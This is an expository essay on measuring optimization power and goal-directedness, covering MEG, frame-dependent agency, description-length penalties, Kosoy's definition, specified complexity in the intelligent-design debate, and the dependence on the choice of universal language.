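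Even with the actions excluded, the measurer has a good deal of freedom in choosing the target. One of the paper's theorems shows that if the variables between a system's decisions and a later target carry all of the system's influence on that target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. Moving the target closer to the system's actions in this way can therefore raise the score and never lowers it. The theorem also bears on a complaint under *Optimization* that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the theorem's condition holds, the means will look at least as much like a goal as the end does.

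The paper's experiments show a fitted goal becoming narrower than the real one. In a simulated four-by-ten grid, an agent tries to reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and trained an optimal policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. The best utility function a neural network found scored between 32 and 36 for every goal size. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the actual reward did.

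The narrower goal predicts where the agent will go next time, even though it looks chosen to fit the agent's past behaviour. It does not reliably predict what the agent would do if someone blocked the nearest squares. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system has been running, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of the grid. They suggest that changing the conditions might distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit, which would bring the method closer to Flint's.

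The measure also needs many observations. If we have only records of what a system did, we average over those records instead of over its policy. The resulting estimate is biased for small samples, although the paper calls it unbiased, because we choose the best-fitting model after seeing the data. Suppose a mouse decides by tossing a coin. Its true score is zero, but if we watch it once, it gets the maximum of 0.69 whichever way it goes, because the choice perfectly fits either a model in which it always seeks the cheese or one in which it always avoids it. After 100 runs, the average error falls to about 0.005.

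### Frames of reference

In all these methods, somebody still chooses the variables, the disturbances or the class of goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no method could avoid this. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which they say requires that the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to its circumstances. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

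Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of response counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

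Hanson's point also applies to goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be understood as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need an outside principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for explanations that help us predict, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

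Even in an experiment, we still have to choose which variable to track. If we open a window, a working thermostat turns up the heating and brings the room back to 20°, while one with a stuck output lets the room get cold. The working thermostat is the steadier device if we track the room's temperature, but not if we track only the output, which never changes in the broken one.

MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier algorithm for detecting agents, published by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in 2023. To use the algorithm, we have to label some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave. In the mouse example, it finds an agent if we include mechanism variables and finds none if we describe the same situation without them. MEG gives the same answer for both descriptions, so it depends less on how we describe the situation, but its answer still depends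 on which variables we allow the goal to refer to.

Abel and colleagues show that we have to make choices, but they also call those choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. The paper doesn't formally define a frame or give a proof, and it leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If prediction turned out to be a good principle, some frames would be better than others, and choosing between them would be no more arbitrary than choosing between two scientific theories.

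In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) reject the view in a footnote. They object that it makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system, so agency could no longer be an objective feature. Abel and colleagues accept this consequence, so the objection doesn't show that they are wrong.

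In the rest of the paper, Kagan and colleagues give a more substantial reply, because they look for a condition for agency in a system's internal workings. They propose that only Class III systems, which change their own rules as a result of what they have done, can be agents. Class I systems respond to their present input and have no memory, and Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules.

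But their own examples suggest that the classes depend on how we describe a system. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of device. It usually switches on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so between the two its output depends on what it was doing before. Whether we find a memory in the thermostat therefore depends on whether we include that detail.

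*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that whether something is an agent depends on what we count as outside it, which of its features we track and how far ahead we look. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because these choices specify the level at which we describe the system. Its claims compare systems under matched choices. Matching choices seems a sensible rule for optimization power too, and would stop a salesman from scoring his own machine with one target class and a competitor's with another. But the rule doesn't determine which class to use. If every string is an allowed target, the stuck register and the machine that writes zeros tie at 20 bits, and if only the number of zeros counts, the stuck register gets at most 2.5 bits.

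## Charging a target for the length of its description

Instead of deciding which targets to allow, we can allow all of them and subtract the number of bits it takes to state each one. The result is called net optimization power:

net OP(x) = OP(x) − K

Here OP(x) is the optimization power of outcome x under some preference ordering, and K is the description length of that ordering in a fixed language.

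The idea comes from Yudkowsky's remark that naming a mind's goal should shorten the total description of what happens. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that we use some of our evidence to show that there is an optimizer at all, some to work out its target, and some to work out its power. The hypothesis leaves an "epistemic profit" only if whatever else it explains or predicts exceeds the evidence used for those three purposes. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but subtracting the target's description length is a simple way to turn the remark into one.

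Ranking a random-looking string of 30 coin flips first scores 30 bits. But to tell someone which string we ranked first, we have to list the flips, which takes about 30 bits, so subtracting the length of the description leaves about zero. Thirty heads in a row also scores 30 bits, but "all heads" is a much shorter description. If it takes 10 bits, 20 remain, even if we thought of that target only after seeing the coins.

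Very few strings have such short descriptions. There are fewer than 2²⁰ descriptions shorter than 20 bits and 2³⁰ possible sequences of flips, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 can keep more than 10 of its 30 bits after the length of its description is subtracted. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) gives the standard definition for strings that lack short descriptions, which calls a string algorithmically random if no program that outputs it is more than some fixed number of bits shorter than the string.

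A very small language for the 20-bit register illustrates this. Each description consists of a five-bit number n, a five-bit number k, and then k digits. It means "starts with n zeros, followed by these k digits", and the remaining digits can be anything. A description is therefore 10 + k bits long. A random register hits the target with probability 2^−(n+k), so hitting it counts as n + k bits of optimization.

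| Target | Earns | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Starts with ten zeros | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten zeros, then 1011001110 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Starts with 0110100011 | 10 | 19 | −9 |
| Exactly 01101000111010110010 | 20 | 29 | −9 |

The net score is always n − 10. Each digit we spell out adds one bit to the score and subtracts one bit from it, so only the zeros at the start increase it.

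### A limit on what chance can do

Penalizing an ordering for the length of its description limits how high a score someone can get by luck, even if they choose the ordering after seeing the outcome. The derivation starts with a fixed baseline distribution and a fixed language, in which ordering i has description length Kᵢ.

1. As with a target named before the run, chance scores at least k bits under any single ordering with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.
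2. To have a net score of at least m under ordering i, an outcome must score at least m + Kᵢ bits before the charge. By step 1, the probability of this is at most 2^−(m+Kᵢ), which equals 2⁻ᵐ × 2^(−Kᵢ).
3. The probability that an outcome does this under at least one ordering can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each ordering, so it is at most 2⁻ᵐ × Σ 2^(−Kᵢ).
4. No description in the language is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^(−Kᵢ) is then at most 1.

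Therefore

P(some ordering gives a net score of at least m) ≤ 2⁻ᵐ

If the results of repeated fair coin flips are read as a description, a particular description of length Kᵢ comes up with probability 2^(−Kᵢ). Two descriptions can't both come up, because one would have to be the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free code doesn't allow. The probabilities of all the descriptions therefore add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

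A measurer can therefore look at the outcome, search through every ordering the language can express, and report the best net score. The probability of reaching 10 net bits by chance alone is still at most 1 in 1,024. If the description length is not subtracted, the same search gives a random register a score of 20 bits every time.

Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses on the same data. If we give 1,024 targets names of equal length, each name takes 10 bits. Someone who declares all of them is certain to score 10 bits, and subtracting the length of the name reduces that score to zero. The charge extends this correction to an unlimited number of targets by subtracting many bits for most of them.

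### What the guarantee requires

We have to fix the baseline beforehand, and the guarantee applies only to chance as that baseline defines it. If someone adds ten bits that can't change to the register but counts all their values as equally likely, every ordering that ranks the impossible states last gains ten bits. The new ordering may need a slightly longer description, but deducting the extra length would remove only a little of that gain.

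We also have to choose the language before seeing the result, since anyone who designs it afterwards can give the observed string a one-bit name. Even a language chosen in advance can favour some goals over others.

The description must pick out the same ordering whatever happens. "Whatever the register now contains is best" is short, but it picks out a different ordering after every run. Step 1 covers one ordering at a time, so we can't count this phrase as a short description of whichever ordering it picks out.

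The outcome has to include every attempt. Suppose someone fills a register with random bits 1,024 times and shows us only a run that starts with ten zeros. The outcome is the whole series, and the target is a statement such as "run number 613 starts with ten zeros". Specifying the run number adds 10 bits to the target's description, which cancels the 10 bits credited for the zeros.

The guarantee is weaker if one description can be the beginning of another. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so if every string counts as a description, each length adds 1 to the sum in step 4. Allowing all lengths from 1 to 30 makes the sum 30 and weakens the guarantee by about 5 bits. Devine (2009), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, notes that marking where a description of length C ends takes at most 2 log₂ C extra bits, a modest addition to a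 long description.

Any valid description in the language, even if it isn't the shortest possible, gives a net score that is safe to report, because a shorter description can only raise the score.

### Splitting a target under the charge

A measurer who splits the ten-zeros machine's target into 1,024 single states can claim 20 bits instead of 10 for whichever one occurs. But specifying that state adds about 10 bits to the target's description, so the net score stays the same. In the small language, "ten zeros" and "ten zeros, then 1011001110" both have a net score of zero.

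The same thing happens with any target. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes the standard two-part code, in which we first describe a set S and then give the position of an item inside it:

K(x) ≲ K(S) + log₂|S|

Here |S| is the number of outcomes in S. If all outcomes are equally likely, narrowing the target from S to the single outcome x adds log₂|S| bits of measured optimization power and lengthens the target's description by at most about log₂|S| bits.

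*Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2014) illustrates this with poker hands. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, so any exact hand has an improbability of 21.3 bits. Its score is that number minus the length of its description. The description first names one of ten categories, which takes 3.3 bits, and then specifies the hand within that category. Only four hands are royal flushes, so specifying one takes another 2 bits, and an exact royal flush scores 16.0 bits. If the target is "any royal flush" instead, the improbability is 19.3 bits and the description takes 3.3, so the score is still 16.0. About half of all hands contain no combination. Describing one of these exactly takes 23.6 bits, so it scores −2.3.

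Splitting does raise the net score if the state that occurs has an unusually short description. Suppose the last ten digits of the ten-zeros machine also happen to be zeros. "All zeros" is no longer than "ten zeros" in the small language, so the net score rises from 0 to 10 bits. This seems right if the question is whether the register is random, because 20 zeros are much stronger evidence against randomness than ten. If the question is whether the machine controls the second half of the register, we should compare it with a machine that leaves that half random, which would produce all zeros there by chance once in 1,024 runs.

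There can't be many such states. We can limit their number using conditional complexity, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines as the length of the shortest program that produces an item when the program gets other information "for free". Here the item is the state and the other information is the larger target. By Kraft's inequality, at most 32 of the 1,024 states can have conditional descriptions of five bits or less, and so save at least five of the usual ten bits. Splitting can't produce a gain on average over all 1,024 states.

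We can also use the two-part code to interpret the highest possible net score. If all outcomes are equally likely, an ordering that ranks the exact outcome first does about as well as any other, apart from a small overhead. That ordering's net score is the number of bits by which we can compress the outcome. The best net score across all orderings therefore measures how much pattern the outcome contains, but not whether anything was aiming at that pattern.

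### Complicated goals

A complicated goal can still get a positive score after we subtract the length of its description, because we subtract that length only once, while a system that keeps reaching the goal adds bits on every trial. Suppose a goal takes 1,000 bits to state, and on each trial the system hits a target that has a baseline probability of 2⁻²⁰, which adds 20 bits. The net score is −980 bits after one trial, zero after 50, and 200 bits after 60.

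A system that hits the target on only half the trials also breaks even, after about 111 trials if we rank series by their number of hits. It needs more than twice as many as the reliable system because there are many ways to get a given number of hits, which makes the result slightly less improbable.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent under the baseline. Fifty photographs of the same room taken within a minute are not 50 independent trials, because if the room is tidy in the first, it will almost certainly be tidy in the rest without further work.

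Subtracting the length of a target's description also gives us a reason to prefer goals that stay the same. "Ten zeros" and "ten zeros until Friday, then ten ones" predict the same outputs until Friday, so they score the same number of bits before the subtraction. The second goal takes longer to describe because we have to specify the day and the new digits, so its net score is lower unless the machine's output does change. This partly answers Hanson's worry about preferences that fit any behaviour, because a goal that switches is still possible but needs enough evidence to outweigh its longer description.

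Repeated trials can also give a positive score to something that isn't optimizing, such as the register permanently stuck at 01101000111010110010. Naming that string in the small language takes 29 bits, which are subtracted once, and each run adds 20, so the net score is −9 after one run, 11 after two and 171 after ten. The positive scores correctly show that the register isn't random, but it would be odd to conclude that it is optimizing for that string.

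Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, a coin that always lands heads. We can just say that it always lands heads, without saying that it wants to. He therefore adds a second requirement in *Measuring Optimization Power*, that there be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. He thinks goals explain a system best when we can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The stuck register doesn't meet the second requirement, because "stuck" explains its output just as well.

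### Scoring policies instead of outcomes

In 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition that applies a similar penalty to a system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. She wanted to tell from behaviour alone whether a system is pursuing a goal, without being misled by an invented reward for doing exactly what the system does. An invented belief, such as that any other behaviour would lead to disaster, can also justify any policy.

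In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment, ζ, such that for every policy π′:

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of π according to the beliefs ζ, and C measures complexity. The reference beliefs ζ₀ give simpler environments more weight, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) penalizes contrived beliefs. In other words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and the beliefs together.

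The invented reward no longer helps, because a utility function that rewards exact copies of π has to contain a description of π. That makes it about as complex as the policy, so g is close to zero. A commenter objected that adding a few lines to a utility function can turn it into a policy, so a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the invented reward, which is why her definition rules it out, but other goals can be much simpler than any policy that achieves them.

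The rules of chess and the goal of checkmate fit on a few pages, but a policy that plays well must either store a lot of knowledge or search through many moves. Kosoy's C therefore includes computing time and memory as well as description length. Otherwise "do whatever is optimal for this goal" would count as a simple policy, however long it took to run. She takes logarithms of the times, so that searching through all n-bit possibilities adds roughly as much to C as storing n bits. She later concluded that a version using description length alone also works, because no program can compute the reference beliefs it uses.

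Kosoy noted that her measure is essentially the same as Yudkowsky's if we fix the utility function and the beliefs, treat the policy as the outcome, and use a baseline that gives a policy of complexity C a weight of 2^(−C). When C is description length, this baseline is a universal prior, roughly the distribution we get by running random programs.

The two measures differ slightly because Kosoy's depends on the simplest policy that does well enough, while Yudkowsky's depends on the total weight of all such policies. If 1,024 policies do well enough and each has a complexity of 100 bits, Kosoy's measure gives 100 bits, while Yudkowsky's gives 90 because their total weight is 2⁻⁹⁰.

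Whether we score policies or outcomes makes a bigger difference. A machine that fills the register with zeros has a net score of 10 bits in the small language because its output is so improbable. Its policy scores about zero, since "write zeros" is about as simple as the goal of having zeros. A program that solves every puzzle of some difficult kind might score only 10 bits on any one puzzle but score high as a policy, because no simple and fast program can do the same. Kosoy's measure is therefore closer to what people mean by skill, but using it requires knowing what a system would do in many situations, while measuring optimization power requires only the outcome.

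*PreDCA*, a post about Kosoy's later proposal for inferring an agent's goals, uses the same trade-off as net optimization power. It makes the probability that an agent has the utility function U proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well)

The logarithm of this expression is the optimization power of the agent's policy minus the description length of U. Each one-bit increase in this difference therefore makes a goal twice as probable.

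A commenter pointed out that, over a long enough life, a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain. If the random policy chooses each action uniformly, the most probable goal would then be "act exactly as this brain would", which is the same problem as with the stuck register. A second commenter argued that this would happen even without a long life, because naming each extra action adds one symbol to the goal but makes the behaviour N times less probable, where N is the number of available actions. This seems to be a mistake, because specifying one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, which exactly offsets the drop in probability. The drop exceeds the added length only if a fixed description, such as that of a brain, predicts more and more actions.

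The solution discussed there draws the random policy from a distribution that favours simple programs. The probability of drawing a copy of the brain is then about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the brain's description in bits. Copying the brain therefore can't score much more than K bits, however long the person lives, and stating the goal takes about K bits.

### Randomness tests and the design debate

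The idea of judging a result by the simplicity of its pattern goes back at least to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (Elsberry and Shallit, 2009) quotes a passage in which he asked why a hundred heads in a row seem extraordinary. He answered that irregular sequences are incomparably more numerous than those that follow "a rule that is easy to grasp".

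In the 1960s, Andrei Kolmogorov made this precise by defining randomness in terms of complexity. According to *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014), his ideas influenced Per Martin-Löf, who was staying in Moscow and later defined randomness using tests. A Martin-Löf test sorts outcomes into nested sets, and the set at level m must have total probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. For each m, the outcomes that reach at least m net bits under some ordering form such a set.

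Devine uses a measure called deficiency in randomness, which is the length of a string minus the length of its shortest description. Two hundred heads in a row take 200 bits to list but only a little more than 8 bits to describe, so their deficiency is about 192 bits. If the coin is fair, a sequence with 180 heads and 20 tails has the same probability as 200 heads, but its deficiency is only about 100 bits because its description has to include the positions of the tails.

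William Dembski used a related idea to argue for intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent agent designed some features of living things. He called an event "specified" if it matches a pattern given independently of the event, and claimed that specified events reveal design if they are improbable enough. He measured improbability in bits, as −log₂ P(E|H), where E is the event and H is a chance hypothesis.

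Elsberry and Shallit objected that this gives no clear rule for telling a legitimate pattern from one fitted to the event afterwards. One of Dembski's examples is Nicholas Caputo, an official who put his own party first on the ballot in 40 of 41 elections, which fits the pattern "41 choices with at most one exception". If the next choice were also an exception, we could change the pattern to "42 choices with at most two exceptions", and Elsberry and Shallit asked what would stop us from continuing until the pattern fits anything.

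Optimization power with a charge for description handles this case fairly well. If a fair coin decides the order, the original pattern scores 35.6 bits and the revised one scores 32.2, while their descriptions are almost the same length. Each further exception lowers the score. If we instead describe exactly where the exceptions occur, the score before the charge stays high but the description gets longer.

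Another of Dembski's examples is a string of 1,000 digits that is supposed to encode the prime numbers from 2 to 89. Elsberry and Shallit found that the string printed in his book leaves out 59, so the obvious description doesn't fit it. We could repair the description by adding "except 59". If we charge the target for the length of its description, the repair adds a few bits to the charge, and we don't have to argue about whether it is legitimate.

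Elsberry and Shallit also challenged design advocates to publish a mathematically rigorous definition of specified complexity. The 2014 version by Ewert and colleagues includes a charge:

A(X, C, p) = −log₂ p(X) − K(X|C)

Here p(X) is the probability of X under a chance hypothesis, and K(X|C) is the length of the shortest description of X given background information C, called the context. This score is net optimization power with the exact outcome ranked first, except that the context can shorten the description. A random string of 1,000 bits scores about −20, because describing it also requires stating its length.

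The measurer can also raise the score through the choice of context, because its length isn't counted. Ewert and colleagues consider the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has a probability of 2^(−204.5) if a machine picks letters and spaces at random. If the context is only the alphabet, the net score is −10.9 bits, leaving aside a fixed overhead for the program. With a dictionary of 615,100 word forms, the score is 25.1 bits. With a dictionary of ten words that include all those in the sentence, it is 168 bits. Someone who chose the ten words after reading the sentence would be moving most of the target's description into the context, where it isn't counted. The guarantee holds only if we either fix the context without looking at the result or add the length of its description to the target's.

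A biased coin shows why a high score doesn't imply design. Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and we flip it 1,000 times. Ewert and colleagues score the result at 343 bits against a fair coin, but they calculated the entropy of each flip with natural logarithms and treated the answer as bits. The correct score is about 62 bits, which is still more than enough to reject the fair coin. Under the biased coin's own probabilities, the score is about −20. They acknowledge that their measure tests only one chance hypothesis and that another may explain the data.

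The choice of hypothesis can matter even more with Dembski's string of prime numbers. He gives the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ by assuming that every digit is a fair coin flip. Elsberry and Shallit calculate that if the digits are random but ones are as common as they are in the string, its improbability falls from 1,000 bits to about 158. If some process picks 24 primes below 100 at random and writes each as a row of ones, the improbability falls to about 111 bits.

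Simple processes can also produce specified results without any designer. One of Elsberry and Shallit's examples starts with an empty string and repeatedly adds the same random binary digit to both ends. After ten steps, the string has 20 digits and reads the same in both directions. Only one in 1,024 strings of that length does this, so the result scores 10 bits for the target "palindrome", and each further step adds another bit. The description "palindrome" stays the same length, so the net score after subtracting that length grows without limit.

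In 1967, Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses arriving every 1.337 seconds. Her team considered an intelligent source and at first named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They rejected that explanation after finding similar signals from other directions, and astronomers now attribute the pulses to spinning neutron stars. The pulses were far too regular to be random noise, but the team still had to compare an intelligent source with natural ones.

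Devine likewise argues that a randomness test can rule out pure chance, but most things in nature are highly ordered, so the choice is usually between design and natural laws. Dembski's method considers natural laws before it eliminates chance. Devine argues that this biases the method toward design, because it never directly compares design with natural laws.

Yudkowsky answers a similar question about his own measure in *Optimization*. He says people often ask whether he is repeating the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit. He agrees that it almost never would. The argument fails because natural selection, unlike random shaking, keeps the mutations that help an organism reproduce, and over a few billion years this can produce a rabbit.

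## Does description length remove the arbitrariness?

Net optimization power depends on the language we use to describe the target. In the small language for the register, "all zeros" takes 10 bits to describe and has a net score of 10. "All ones" is just as regular, but the language has no abbreviation for a run of ones, so we must write out all 20 digits. Its description takes 30 bits and its net score is −10.

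The usual defence is the invariance theorem. It applies to universal languages, in which we can write any program that we could write in any other language. If U and V are two universal languages, there is a constant c such that, for every item x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To see why, take the shortest description of x in V and put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. The result is a description of x in U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

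Researchers in this field therefore tend to treat the choice of language as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

That attitude suits theorems about endlessly long strings, but the invariance theorem doesn't limit the size of c, and it adds no information about a single finite problem. The register has 1,048,576 states, and even without the theorem, any two ways of assigning lengths to finitely many states differ by at most some constant.

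### Choosing the language to fit the result

Suppose the register fills at random and comes out as 01101000111010110010. We can invent a language in which the description "0" means exactly that string, and every description from the old language gets a 1 in front of it. No description is the beginning of another, and if the old language was universal, so is the new one. The string's description shrinks from 29 bits to 1, so its net score rises from −9 to 19. Every other target's description grows by one bit, so its score falls by 1. The same trick works for any outcome, so a measurer who can no longer choose the target freely can still get a high score by choosing the language to fit the outcome.

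The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1955 with a puzzle about emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or blue and we have not. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. Which description is simpler depends on the words we start with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning observation, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if already observed, otherwise green).

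The same puzzle arises for the register. Call a digit "zerone" if it is 0 up to Friday and 1 afterwards, and "onero" if it is the reverse. The goal "ten zeros until Friday, then ten ones" can then be described as "ten zerones", while the steady goal "ten zeros" becomes "ten zerones until Friday, then ten oneros". Picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so each language describes one of the goals in roughly 15 fewer bits than the other. Penalising long descriptions seemed to explain why we should prefer goals that stay the same, but the explanation works only if we already prefer the language with "zero" in it.

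Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of universal machine. The method gives more prior weight to strings with shorter programs. After a long row of zeros, it can still predict a one, because on a "gruesome" machine the program that switches to ones is shorter than the program that continues with zeros.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In one of their constructions, about half of the prior weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.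 AIXI then sticks to that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. If the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI does the same, which makes it less accurate than random guessing.

The agent can't learn from experience that it is mistaken, because the disastrous environment looks exactly like the normal ones until the agent deviates, and it never does. Prediction is less vulnerable to this problem, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter also show that under a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments.

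Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence is vulnerable to the same trick. If her reference beliefs already include the belief that any departure from a policy leads to disaster, there is no penalty for holding it.

### Four replies

One reply is to fix the language before the run. This stops anyone from fitting it to the result, and the guarantee against chance then holds for any language, even an odd one. If we had adopted the one-bit name for 01101000111010110010 a year earlier and the register then produced that string, the 19 net bits would be legitimate. Adopting a language amounts to declaring every target in advance and dividing a fixed amount of credit among them, where a target with a description of K bits gets a share of 2^(−K). But we still choose how to divide the credit, so two people who chose their languages beforehand can legitimately disagree about "all ones" by 20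 bits.

We could instead allow any language but add the length of its description in the old language to the length of the target's description. If the new language takes L bits to describe and the target takes K bits in the new language, then L + K bits are enough to describe the target in the old one. The original guarantee therefore covers any language invented after seeing the result. To define the one-bit name for the register's string, we have to spell out the string, so we no longer save the 28 bits.

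This completely prevents the cheat, but it still relies on the old language. Leike and Hutter consider a similar rule for AIXI, which requires the new machine and a reference machine each to have a short interpreter for the other. They object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the rule would do little to exclude a machine that enforces a simple policy, because the interpreter's length depends on how complicated the policy is and on the reward below which the agent gives up on it. "Do nothing" is a very simple policy, and if the agent gives up at an expected reward of 1/1,024, the interpreter in the other direction needs only 10 bits.

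Markus Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so if computers repeatedly emulated each other at random, the unnatural ones should turn up rarely and the long-run frequencies would give a neutral weighting. He proved that no stable set of frequencies exists for the set of all computers, and he argues that other attempts will probably fail for the same reason. Restricting the set of computers may remove some of the dependence on a reference machine, but someone has to choose the restriction.

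The third reply is that enough evidence outweighs any constant. This works well for the stuck register, which adds 20 bits with every run. Two people whose languages differ by 28 bits about its string disagree over the first run or two, but after 100 runs they agree on a score near 2,000 bits. We can follow the practice of accepting only claims that hold in every universal language. In all of them, the stuck register's net score eventually becomes positive, and the chance that a random register ever reaches m net bits is at most 2⁻ᵐ. We can't make such a claim about the score of a single run, because a language can always give the outcome a one-bit name or add a thousand useless bits to every description.

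More runs before Friday don't help us choose between "ten zeros" and "ten zerones", since both earn the same bits on each run. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short string we can always choose a universal Turing machine that predicts whatever continuation we like. It recommends putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, before the data so that the string is never short. This seems sensible, and it is roughly what people do when they assume that a machine will work the same way on Saturdays as on other days. The score for a new machine then depends on what we learned from old ones.

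The last reply is to allow only languages whose basic terms stand for real properties. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a microscopic device that reads and writes long tapes. The device is too small to have arbitrary data built into it, so the laws of nature may determine which strings count as simple. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

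Of the four, this reply comes closest to answering Goodman. A detector for green needs only a light sensor, while a detector for grue also needs some record of what has been observed, whichever word its builder learned first. But nobody has worked out how to convert volumes or numbers of parts into bits without further choices. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that any solution must define a class of natural machines that excludes those giving arbitrary weights to hypotheses.

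### When the constant is too large to ignore

Ebtekar and Hutter calculate how large the constant could be in physics. They consider two computers so different that each needs a 12-gibibyte interpreter to run programs written for the other, far larger than any practical interpreter they know of. The two computers' values for a system's entropy would differ by up to 10¹¹ bits, or less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for anything large enough to see.

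For a 20-bit register, it is five billion times the highest possible score. Even a 100-kilobyte interpreter contains 800,000 bits, and the stuck register would need 40,000 runs to score that many. MacDermott's robot, at 11 bits per room, would have to tidy about 73,000 rooms. These are worst cases, and two simple languages will usually give much closer scores. But a net score smaller than the length of the interpreter between two reasonable languages should be reported with the language used to calculate it.

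### Simple regularities

Even if everyone agreed on a language, very dull outcomes would get very high scores. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this with two tasks in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. The first is to output 10 million identical bits, and the second is to output 10 million bits that sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file.

The first task has two solutions, all zeros and all ones, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky's reply calls it the "alternating-bits problem", but there are also exactly two perfectly alternating strings, so the score would be the same.) The second task has far more solutions, so it scores lower. If there are 2^5,000,000 nice songs of that length, writing one scores 5 million bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, and Ord thought that solving the second takes more intelligence.

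Subtracting the target's description length makes the contrast worse. The rule about neighbouring bits might take 200 bits to write down, which leaves 9,999,799 bits. A definition of "nice song" would have to include a good deal about human hearing and taste, so far more would be subtracted from the song's score.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we invent the short program in our heads without noticing any effort, and then judge the task by what remains. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle with every bit, and might also find songs easy. If we had to try strings at random, and a sealed device told us only whether each one was right, the first task would be harder. Yudkowsky said Ord was describing impressiveness, which has to be built from a more basic notion of optimization and facts about how humans search.

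This is a fair defence, but accepting it means giving up the claim that more bits mean more skill. In another commenter's example, a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him cleverer for it.

Yudkowsky requires that no description without goals be better than the one with goals. This excludes the coin that always lands heads, and it also excludes Ord's row of identical bits. "Every bit is zero" predicts all ten million bits, and adding that the system wants zeros makes the description longer without predicting anything more.

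The friend who drives to the airport meets the requirement. If the friend starts from a different street each time, listing the turns for 100 trips takes about 1,585 bits. "Drives to the airport" describes all 100 trips in a few words, and anyone with a map can work out the turns from it.

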